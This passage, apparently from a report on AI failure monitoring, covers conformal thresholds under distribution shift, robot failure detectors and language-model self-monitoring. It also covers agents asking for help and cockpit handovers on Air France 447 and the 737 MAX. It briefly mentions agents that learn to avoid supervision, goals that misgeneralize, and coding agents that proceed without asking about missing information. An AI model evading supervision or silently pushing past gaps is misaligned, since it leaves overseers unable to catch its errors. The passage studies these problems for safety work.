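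The absence of a flag changes the odds far less. The monitor misses 55 failures among 989,956 unflagged conversations, so the chance of a failure falls only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 18,000.

A second check on the flagged conversations can greatly improve precision. If it confirms 90 per cent of the real failures and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the false alarms, about 41 failures and 100 false alarms remain, a precision of 29 per cent. This assumes that the second monitor does not repeat the first one's mistakes, but related models often make the same mistakes.

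### Choosing a threshold from a risk–coverage curve

A developer can compare all possible thresholds on a *risk–coverage curve*. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system handles itself, and *risk* is the error rate among those cases. Jaeger and colleagues recommend comparing monitors by the area under this curve, but setting a threshold means picking one point on it.

The table does this for the five-answer example from the first section. The system accepts the answers with the lowest signals and sends the rest for checking. The last two columns give the total cost in checks.

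| Answers accepted | Coverage | Risk | Total cost if an error costs 4 checks | Total cost if an error costs 1.5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | none | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 60% | 1/3 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 80% | 1/4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 100% | 2/5 | 8 | 3 |

Given the same signal, the system should accept two answers if avoiding an error is worth 4 checks. If avoiding an error is worth only 1.5 checks, the system should accept four answers, even though one of them is wrong.

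A curve measured on old cases is a guide to new ones only if there are many old cases and the new ones resemble them. For example, Phillips and colleagues' thresholds sometimes missed their error targets by a wide margin on new questions.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* allows for the luck of the sample and gives a threshold with a guarantee. It requires a score that is higher when a case fits the model's expectations less well. It also requires a *calibration set*, a collection of cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. For a classifier, the method goes as follows:

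1. Choose an error allowance α, such as 10 per cent.
2. Score each of the n calibration cases, for example as one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new case, keep every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and an allowance of 10 per cent, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.80, the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. When the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, the system keeps the first two. If only one answer is kept, it can go straight to the user, but several answers are a reason to ask or look further.

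The guarantee comes from ranking the score of the new case's right answer with the 99 calibration scores. If all the cases come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. The system therefore keeps the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, though the system will then have to keep more answers. The formal version of the same-source condition is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new one would not change their joint probability.

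The same method can set a threshold for flags. If the 99 calibration cases are all sound, the system will flag at most 10 per cent of future sound cases from the same source.

The 90 per cent is an average over all cases. A system could keep the right answer for 95 per cent of ordinary patients but only 45 per cent of patients with a rare condition, and still meet the target if one patient in ten had the condition. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the true rate for any one set typically lies within about three percentage points of 90. With fewer than nine, the position in step 3 exceeds the number of scores, and no finite threshold can meet a 10 per cent allowance.

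### When the guarantee fails

A shift in the data, which is often what a monitor is meant to detect, also breaks the condition that the guarantee depends on. If a hospital replaces its scanner and the model becomes less accurate, the threshold stays at 0.80. The sets may then contain the right answer only 60 per cent of the time, and they may look no different.

*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) proves that no method can avoid this problem without assumptions about the shift. Suppose a system predicts a range for tomorrow's temperature from past temperatures and this morning's weather map. The same data could precede many different shifts in the weather, and the system would give the same range before all of them. If that range is finite, some shift would almost certainly put the temperature outside it, so only an infinite range is safe against every possible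 shift.

The guarantee weakens gradually if the shift is small. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) shows that it falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − ρ, where ρ is the *total variation distance* between the old and new sources, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.15, the guaranteed rate falls from 90 to 75 per cent. If a detector can perfectly separate the new inputs from the old ones, ρ is 1 and there is no guarantee. The system may still do well on such inputs, because the formula gives only the worst case.

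Researchers have several ways of adapting the method to a shift, and each requires information that may be hard to get. *Weighted* conformal prediction gives more influence to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), it restores the guarantee when the inputs have changed but the relation between inputs and answers has not. It also requires the ratio of the new source's density to the old one's at each input. People rarely know this ratio, and errors in estimating it can void the guarantee. Another approach protects against a family of shifts, but the user has to specify the family in advance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) found that this made the answer sets much larger than necessary.

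In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) recalibrate a classifier's sets of candidate answers on new, unlabeled inputs, using the model's own labels in place of the right answers. They prove a lower limit on how often a set contains the right answer, which depends on the classifier's error on the old data and the size of the shift. On three datasets of small images, the method recovered some of the lost reliability but produced larger sets.

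Adaptive conformal inference changes the error allowance as the true answers arrive. With a target of 10 per cent and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the allowance by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. In a COVID-19 case study, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that the method restored the target error rate even after a severe shift, but made its prediction sets much less informative. The paper also reports that two standard tests detected a shift on every task, but could not distinguish the tasks where conformal prediction failed badly from those where it held up.

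Acting on a threshold can also cause a distribution shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that interacting agents behave differently when they update their safety margins, so their future scores may no longer resemble the ones used to set the margins. The paper's method adjusts the threshold to allow for this.

### Stopping a robot before it fails

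Robots that learn from human demonstrations can fail in too many ways to list. In a task that required putting a square piece on a peg, the piece sometimes slipped out of the gripper, landed at an angle or stayed on the table. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore built FAIL-Detect, a detector that learns only from successful attempts.

FAIL-Detect computes a score from the robot's cameras and sensors. In the version that worked best, a network learns to turn observations from successful attempts into numbers that follow a bell curve around zero. Unfamiliar observations tend to land far from zero, and the score is the squared distance from zero. Because the score of a normal attempt rises and falls as the robot works, the detector uses conformal prediction to set a separate limit for each moment of the task. It averages the scores of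 successful calibration attempts at that moment and adds a margin. The detector flags a new attempt if its score exceeds the limit at any point.

If conditions are unchanged, at most a share α of successful attempts will exceed the limit. This guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. The same is true of FIPER, which flags an attempt only when one predictor rates the observations as unusual and another rates the robot's planned actions as uncertain. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), which introduced FIPER, notes that a guarantee on missed failures would require examples of failure.

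FAIL-Detect's *balanced accuracy* was about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that a detector catches and the share of successes that it lets through. Both figures average the best score for each setting, which a user would have to guess in advance, and the real-robot tests had only 50 attempts, compared with 2,000 in simulation. The detector was fast enough to be useful, taking about 0.04 seconds per step, while a rival that compares 256 predicted actions took 1.45. On average, it flagged failures before a successful attempt would have finished.

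The limits held up in simulation when Xu and colleagues moved the camera by ten centimetres mid-task. On real robots, they crumpled the towel the robot had to fold and put a spatula beside it, and in another task they gave the robot a towel of a new colour. With limits set under normal conditions, most of the detectors they tried flagged most attempts, sometimes including nearly all the successful ones. The successful attempts were often slow and jerky, so Xu and colleagues suggest that some may have deserved a flag. Setting new limits from successful attempts under the new conditions helped, but someone first has to notice the change and collect those attempts. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) also sets its limits from successful attempts alone, so it probably has the same weakness.

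A flag from a detector like this does not help the robot choose what to do next. Ho, Ginting and colleagues address this problem in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), using a robot that reads gauges on industrial sites. They trained one model on videos of successful readings and another on known failures, such as a pipe hiding the gauge, and gave each its own threshold. A video that fits only the first model is a success, and one that fits only the second is a known failure, for which developers can prepare a specific correction. A video that fits neither, such as one with glare, is an anomaly. The system sorted the three kinds with over 90 per cent accuracy, but the test covered only 135 videos from two sites. Ho and colleagues do not claim the conformal guarantee, because they cannot assume that the calibration videos and the new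 ones are exchangeable.

### Telling a model to doubt itself

A language model can also respond to a flag by rechecking its own work. Many systems ask the model to state its confidence after each reasoning step, so that it can return to an earlier step when its confidence drops. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested separately whether stated confidence drops after a mistake and whether low stated confidence leads to a correction.

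Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters made 15,200 attempts at school and competition mathematics problems. After each step, they stated how confident they were in that step and in everything so far. Theron kept the problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others. Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for the first wrong step in each attempt, without seeing the confidence figures, which left 2,017 attempts with an error. In a check on 100 solutions with known errors, Claude found the exact step in 85, and it passed 97 of 100 sound solutions.

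The models' confidence hardly changed when they went wrong. At the first wrong step, their average confidence that every step so far was correct ranged from 95.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 99.9% for Phi-4. Llama-3.1-8B's confidence dropped by at least 10 points at 8.7% of its first errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. The other three models showed such a drop at no more than 1.6% of their first errors.

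Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as off track, so later steps were more likely to count as errors. The step number alone separated wrong steps from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. Among steps with the same number, the confidence figure scored between 0.500 and 0.561. The models also didn't account for how small doubts about each step add up. If each of six steps has a 95 per cent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are right is 74 per cent. But the models mostly gave nearly the same confidence figure for the whole solution as for the latest step.

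To test whether low stated confidence leads a model to correct itself, Theron cut each solution off after its first wrong step, replaced the model's own confidence with 10 per cent or 95 per cent, and had the model continue eight times. He did the same with correct solutions, cut off at similar points. The models corrected more of their errors with the low figure than with the high one, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, but they also went wrong on more of the solutions that had been correct.

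| Model | Errors corrected, 95% tag → 10% tag | Sound solutions that stayed right, 95% tag → 10% tag | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 45% |

The last column shows how precise a monitor must be before inserting doubt at every flag does more good than harm. If its precision is π, each flag changes the model's accuracy on average by

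π × gain − (1 − π) × harm

where the gain is the rise in corrections and the harm is the loss of sound solutions. This is positive when

π > harm / (harm + gain)

For Llama, the harm is 13.0 points and the gain is 10.2, so the break-even precision is 13.0/23.2, or 56 per cent. The monitor from the earlier example, with 0.45 per cent precision, would make Llama nearly 13 points worse on the steps it flagged. The formula applies to any automatic response if we can measure its effects on both failing and sound cases.

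Theron's break-even figures may be somewhat too low, because he measured the gains against an inserted 95 per cent. A system that doesn't intervene would leave the model's own figure in place, and Llama corrected 13.4 per cent of its errors in that condition. The gain over doing nothing is then only 7.4 points, and if the harm is still 13.0, the break-even precision is 64 per cent. The same adjustment raises Mistral's break-even precision from 67 to 81 per cent.

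Instructing the models to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence fell below 50 per cent strengthened the effect. The low-confidence tag then led Qwen to correct 38.0 per cent of its errors and Phi-4 38.5 per cent. Llama rechecked its work in about 92 per cent of its continuations, but it did so just as often when the step was correct, so its break-even precision rose slightly to 59 per cent. Even when told outright that the step contained an error, the models corrected only 13 to 43 per cent of their errors.

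In the tests, the doubt was always raised at the first wrong step, which helped the models more than a real monitor could be expected to. A real monitor would check every step. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of sound steps, it would get through five of them without a false alarm only 77 per cent of the time. Theron did not test large models or models trained to reason at length, and the Phi-4 results rest on only 25 problems. He also leaves open whether the models' word probabilities would have revealed the errors that their stated confidence did not.

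### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that takes a long series of actions, any of which might cause irreparable harm. Even an agent with a 99.99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one, so a good average is not enough. The agent can't learn safely by trial and error, but it can ask a *mentor*, who shows it what they would do in the same situation.

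They first prove that if the agent asks its mentor less and less often, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and chooses the safe action for each one independently, so advice about one region reveals nothing about the others. The agent therefore has to guess wherever it has not asked. Because the regions are small, each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but as wrong guesses accumulate, the risk builds up to near certainty.

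The agent can succeed under two further assumptions. One is that the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a known family that ordinary methods can learn. The other is *local generalization*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

|μ(x, advice for x) − μ(x, advice for x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in situation x, and L is a constant. If L is 0.1 and the situations are 0.02 apart, using the advice for the other situation changes that chance by at most 0.002.

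Plaut and colleagues describe an agent that learns by occasionally asking a mentor questions. The agent proposes an action, then finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor and does as the mentor does. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. Learning keeps the number of mistakes small, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm each one does. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, and its rate of questions both shrink towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

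In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to an agent that must also do its job well, and whose actions affect which situations it meets next. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because the rate of questions falls so slowly. The number of questions over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of quantities that describe a situation. Leaving constants aside, an agent that takes a million steps asks about 32,000 questions if n is 1, 530,000 if n is 10 and 930,000 if n is 100. Giving the agent data to learn from before it starts could reduce the number of questions considerably.

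The theory also requires the agent to measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect OOD detector, which nobody has. In their X-ray example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry much the same risk. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the agent's measure must treat the two as very different, so it has to reflect what matters medically. They argue that the agent only needs to recognise unfamiliar situations, which is easier than building a complete description of them. But a detector can mistake an unfamiliar input for a familiar one, as with the dogs and cats in Li, Lu and colleagues' tests, and an agent that relied on it would go ahead without asking.

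The guarantee also depends on having a mentor who is almost always safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no such mentor is available, it may be better not to use AI for the task. The proof assumes that the agent follows the algorithm, so the guarantee does not cover an agent that has learned to avoid supervision.

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent learns a goal that matched the intended one in training but not elsewhere. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested whether an agent with this problem could do better at a video game by asking a more competent agent for its next move. Asking when it was uncertain about its own move improved its results, even when it asked very rarely. However, it often began to ask repeatedly only after it had made its mistake, which is too late if the mistake is irreversible.

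Coding agents also often fail to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two conflicting instructions, in each of 300 programming and database tasks. To solve a task, the agent had to fill every gap, which it could do only by asking a simulated person played by another language model. The table shows the results for the database tasks. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that addressed a gap.

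| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4 per cent when it had to ask for missing information. The scoring is harsh, since an agent that notices each of four gaps with probability 0.6 notices all four only 13 per cent of the time. Newer models have since replaced the four tested, but the low recall is still a warning, because these models could do the work and mostly did not realise that they lacked information.

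Many of the gaps became visible only after the agent started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions from the task description alone, without looking at the database, its recall fell from 61 to 11 per cent. A system that checks for uncertainty only at the start would therefore miss most of these gaps.

Agents can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for asking about real gaps without asking too much. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. Its questions went to a simulated person who always knew the answer and replied at once, so the results don't account for the delays and mistakes of real helpers.

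## What happens when the flag is passed to a person?

A person who receives a flag may be busy with something else, and has to work out what is wrong and what to do about it, sometimes within seconds. Airliners have passed problems to their pilots this way for decades, and investigators publish detailed reconstructions when the handover fails. Three crashes that began with faulty sensor readings show how this can happen.

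### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, concludes that ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The aircraft's computers compare several airspeed measurements and look for sudden drops. When the measurements stopped agreeing, the computers rejected them and disconnected the autopilot and the automatic thrust control. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the designers intended this. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to take over.

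The aircraft also lost the automatic protections that normally prevent a stall. A wing stalls when the angle at which it meets the air, called the *angle of attack*, becomes too steep and the wing can no longer hold the aircraft up.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | The co-pilot who is not flying says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display becomes valid again |
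| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, and goes on for 54 seconds |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The computers had detected the contradiction, and one co-pilot had correctly named the problem within 11 seconds. But the other had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. In less than a minute it was outside the range of conditions in which it could fly. The engines and control surfaces worked normally to the end. The airline had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, which relies on setting a suitable pitch and thrust, but neither co-pilot called for it.

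The BEA puts part of the blame on the displays. The messages listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the protections, but none stated that the computers had rejected the airspeeds. The messages also replaced one another quickly, and reading them distracted the pilots from flying. Pilots learn to use these messages to find the right procedure, so the investigators recommended that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) study a dedicated warning for such cases.

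A clearer message might not have been enough, since the crew already knew they had lost their airspeed readings. Neither co-pilot had practised the procedure or manual flying at high altitude. Their simulator exercises followed scenarios they largely knew in advance, and so could not prepare them for the surprise.

The stall warning then became misleading. The system treats the angle of attack as invalid when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots, and without a valid angle the warning stops. As the aircraft fell, its measured speed repeatedly dropped below that limit while the real angle of attack stayed above 35 degrees. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. The pilots had no easy way to tell whether silence meant that the wing was safe or that the system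 had no usable data. The BEA thinks that it was probably already too late to recover when the captain returned, but that the on-and-off warning made it harder for him to understand what was happening.

### Two sensors on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Airbus computers compared their sensors and handed control to the pilots. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a single sensor and kept acting on its readings. Lion Air flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

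The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains the software in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*. The aircraft's large engines sit further forward than on earlier 737s, and at high angles of attack they make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing therefore added MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilts the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor wrongly read high, the following happened:

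1. MCAS pushed the nose down.
2. The pilot held a switch to tilt the tail back, and then released it.
3. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again.

Each command moved the tail by another fixed amount, regardless of its current position. After several commands, the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

A repair shop had miscalibrated a replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, and the aircraft's left and right readings differed by about 21 degrees. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the Ethiopian aircraft's left reading became wrong ten seconds after the pilots raised the nose for take-off. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. It complains that the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident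 Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) left out the evidence the NTSB had supplied for this.

The unit that processes these readings can detect a broken electrical circuit and mark the data as invalid. It cannot detect a bent vane or a bad calibration, so it marks the wrong number "valid" and passes it on. This resembles a confident error, because only a comparison with the other sensor could have revealed the fault.

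Boeing intended every 737 MAX to show the message AOA DISAGREE when the two angle-of-attack readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. But the message worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. The Lion Air aircraft did not have the gauge, so the message did not appear, although the 21-degree difference was large enough to trigger it. The message might not have saved the flight, because it would not have told the pilots that MCAS was moving the tail. The crew already had a stall warning and messages that their airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. Air traffic control gave them eight changes of heading while they tried to complete the airspeed checklist, and they had not finished it when they lost control.

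On the previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moves the tail, and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could diagnose and handle the fault. It ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure but let the model keep flying. One crew's success was weak evidence for that conclusion, and the Ethiopian crash followed four months later. For the redesign, the FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

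### How the redesigned software uses disagreement

The new software compares the two sensors' readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a light labelled SPEED TRIM FAIL. Boeing chose the limit to allow for the sensors' tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. The software can't determine which reading is right, but it doesn't have to, because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS.

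When the sensors differ by less, a second filter takes the middle value of three numbers: the two new readings and its own previous output. If the previous output was 3.0 degrees and the sensors now read 3.2 and 6.0, the filter gives 3.2. If the next readings are 3.1 and 0.5, it gives 3.1, so a sensor that jumps around has little effect on the result.

Boeing also limited the damage a wrong reading can do if it gets past these checks. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises above its limit, and it must stop while the pilots still have enough control with the column alone. The FAA reports one exception to the comparison. If a sensor's circuit fails outright, the software identifies the failed sensor and keeps MCAS running on the other. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and even then MCAS could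 act only once.

The AOA DISAGREE alert now works on every 737 MAX, whether or not the airline has the angle-of-attack gauge. It still appears only when the sensors differ by 10 degrees, while the software disables MCAS at 5.5. A lasting difference of 7 degrees would disable MCAS and turn on the SPEED TRIM FAIL light without telling the pilots that the sensors disagree. Pilots on Air France 447 weren't shown the cause either, but the omission matters much less here because the light doesn't require them to do anything. The revised AOA DISAGREE checklist sends pilots straight to the unreliable airspeed checklist, which now has a step for finding a reliable speed without looking up figures in a table.

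### When people stop believing warnings

People who hear many false or unimportant alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem known in hospitals and elsewhere as *alarm fatigue*. The cause is usually low precision. A nurse who has found nothing wrong after the last fifty alarms has good reason to doubt the next one, even if it is real.

Air France 447 offers two examples. When an A330 has lost its normal protections, moderate turbulence at cruising height can briefly set off the stall warning without any real danger. The BEA found that crews in earlier incidents of this kind tended to treat the warning as false, and concluded that other crews might well have ignored the first brief warnings on Air France 447 too. Similarly, radio contact over that part of the Atlantic failed so often that air traffic controllers saw nothing unusual when the flight went silent. The crew should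 have made contact at about 2:20, but no control centre sent an alert until 8:22.

Because of alarm fatigue, a more sensitive monitor can lead the whole system to catch fewer failures. The share of failures that people catch is the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of flagged failures that the reviewer recognises. The monitor in the previous section's example caught 45 per cent of failures, and about one flag in 223 was real. A reviewer who checks 50 flags a day would see a real failure about every four or five days. If she recognises 60 per cent of the real failures she sees, the system catches 27 per cent of all failures. A looser threshold might raise the monitor's recall to 56 per cent but double the number of flags. If she then hurries and recognises only 40 per cent, the system catches 22 per cent.

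These percentages for the reviewer are invented. A developer would have to measure the real ones, for example by mixing known failures into the queue and counting how many the reviewers find. Developers can also fix the causes of false alarms. When Boeing tested its new software, a warning light came on because the two flight control computers were using slightly different input data. Boeing changed the software so that the light would come on only when intended.

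### What a flag should tell its recipient

The crews in these accidents lacked information that a good flag would have given them. The table compares what they had with what an AI system might provide, using the example of an assistant that drafts prescriptions for a doctor.

| What the recipient needs to know | Air France 447 | Lion Air 610 | Prescription assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What disagrees | No message named the conflicting airspeeds | The message about the sensors was not available | Three of five drafts give 5 mg and two give 50 mg |
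| What still works | The engines and controls were sound, but the crew had to work this out | The right-hand sensor was sound, but nothing identified it | All five drafts agree on the drug, and the patient's record is up to date |
| How long there is to decide | The aircraft left its safe range in less than a minute | MCAS could act again five seconds after each correction | The order goes to the pharmacy in 20 minutes |

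A message such as "low confidence" leaves these questions unanswered. The doctor would have to check the whole prescription or ignore the flag. If the message shows the two doses, she can look up the right one in a few seconds.

The system often can't determine everything in the table, such as which of two conflicting values is right. It can still usefully show both, with a note that it has not chosen between them. On Air France 447, by contrast, the guidance bars on the pilots' displays kept vanishing and reappearing. The BEA suggests that their return made them more credible, and they may have led the pilot to think that his actions were right.

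Whether to involve a person depends on the time available. A software agent can usually wait for an answer before it sends an email or deletes a file, so asking does little harm beyond the delay. A robot arm or an aircraft may not be able to wait. In that case, the system must first do something safe on its own, as the redesigned 737 does when it disables MCAS, and a person can then find the cause.

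### Passing difficult cases to doctors

A diagnostic model can handle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a doctor. Paplhám and colleagues found that images that confuse models often confuse people too, so the doctor's average error rate is a poor basis for estimating the benefit of passing these cases on.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans. It is confident about 800 and gets 16 of them wrong. It is unsure about the other 200 and gets 60 of them wrong. A doctor reading all 1,000 would make 60 errors, an overall error rate of 6 per cent, but 44 of those errors would be on the 200 scans the model was unsure about.

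| Arrangement | Errors |
|---|---|
| The model reads everything | 76 |
| The doctor reads everything | 60 |
| The doctor reads the 200 difficult scans, estimated from her average | 28 |
| The doctor reads the 200 difficult scans, actual result | 60 |
| The same, but she accepts the model's answer on a random half of them | 68 |

In this example, passing the difficult cases to the doctor saves her 800 readings and results in no more errors than she would make alone. The total is still well above the 28 errors that her average suggests. The benefit depends on her judging these cases herself. If she accepted the model's answer every time, the flag would prevent no errors and the total would return to 76, as the last row shows.

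Doctors may also lose practice if a model handles all the routine cases. The Air France co-pilots had to take over at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies and where they had never trained to fly by hand. A hospital can keep its doctors in practice by still giving them some routine cases, which also serve as a sample for finding errors the model did not flag.

### Does expressed doubt improve decisions?

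A model can also give its answer with a warning that it might be wrong, and leave the decision to the user. People liked the expressions of uncertainty that Liu, Caciularu and colleagues' method produced, but that doesn't show that reading them leads to better decisions.

Doubt can lead someone to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one, and the break-even formula from Theron's results on language models also applies to people. Suppose a warning leads doctors to correct 20 per cent of wrong answers but also to replace 10 per cent of right answers with wrong ones. The warning then helps only if more than 10/(10 + 20), or a third, of the flagged answers are wrong. If only a fifth are wrong, accuracy on the flagged cases falls by four percentage points.

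A study of such warnings therefore needs to record what people decided before and after they saw them, separately for right and wrong answers. An increase in how often people change their minds doesn't show that the warnings help, because it could come entirely from doctors giving up correct diagnoses.

### What regulators require

The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* describes a binding directive that required US operators to install the new flight control software and the display update that generates the disagreement alert before returning the aircraft to service. By contrast, under European law, whoever receives a BEA recommendation must report what they have done or are considering, but they don't have to follow it.

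The most important European text on machine learning in aviation is still a proposal, so it does not bind manufacturers. In this notice of proposed amendment, EASA sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, based on the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Those requirements include human oversight, so the people in charge of a system must be able to notice anomalies and to override or stop it. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the agency opened the proposal to three months of public comment and planned a second proposal for 2026, which would write the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation.

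EASA has also published guidelines on AI that learns from data, which use the idea of an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. Suppose a system uses a camera to find the runway, and its domain is daylight, clear air and paved runways. Software can check the time of day and the reported visibility against fixed limits, much as NASA's software checked ozone readings against 180 units. But a runway with unfamiliar markings might meet every listed condition and still be unlike anything in the training images. Detecting this difference requires a signal computed from the image itself, such as the distances between feature vectors described earlier.

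Someone also has to decide where the domain ends. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA's framework sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on how to do this. Developers have to define the conditions for the whole system, then for the part that uses machine learning, and then for each neural network in it, and they must be able to trace each definition back to the previous one. If they omit a condition at the first step, a monitor that checks only the listed conditions will not flag it.
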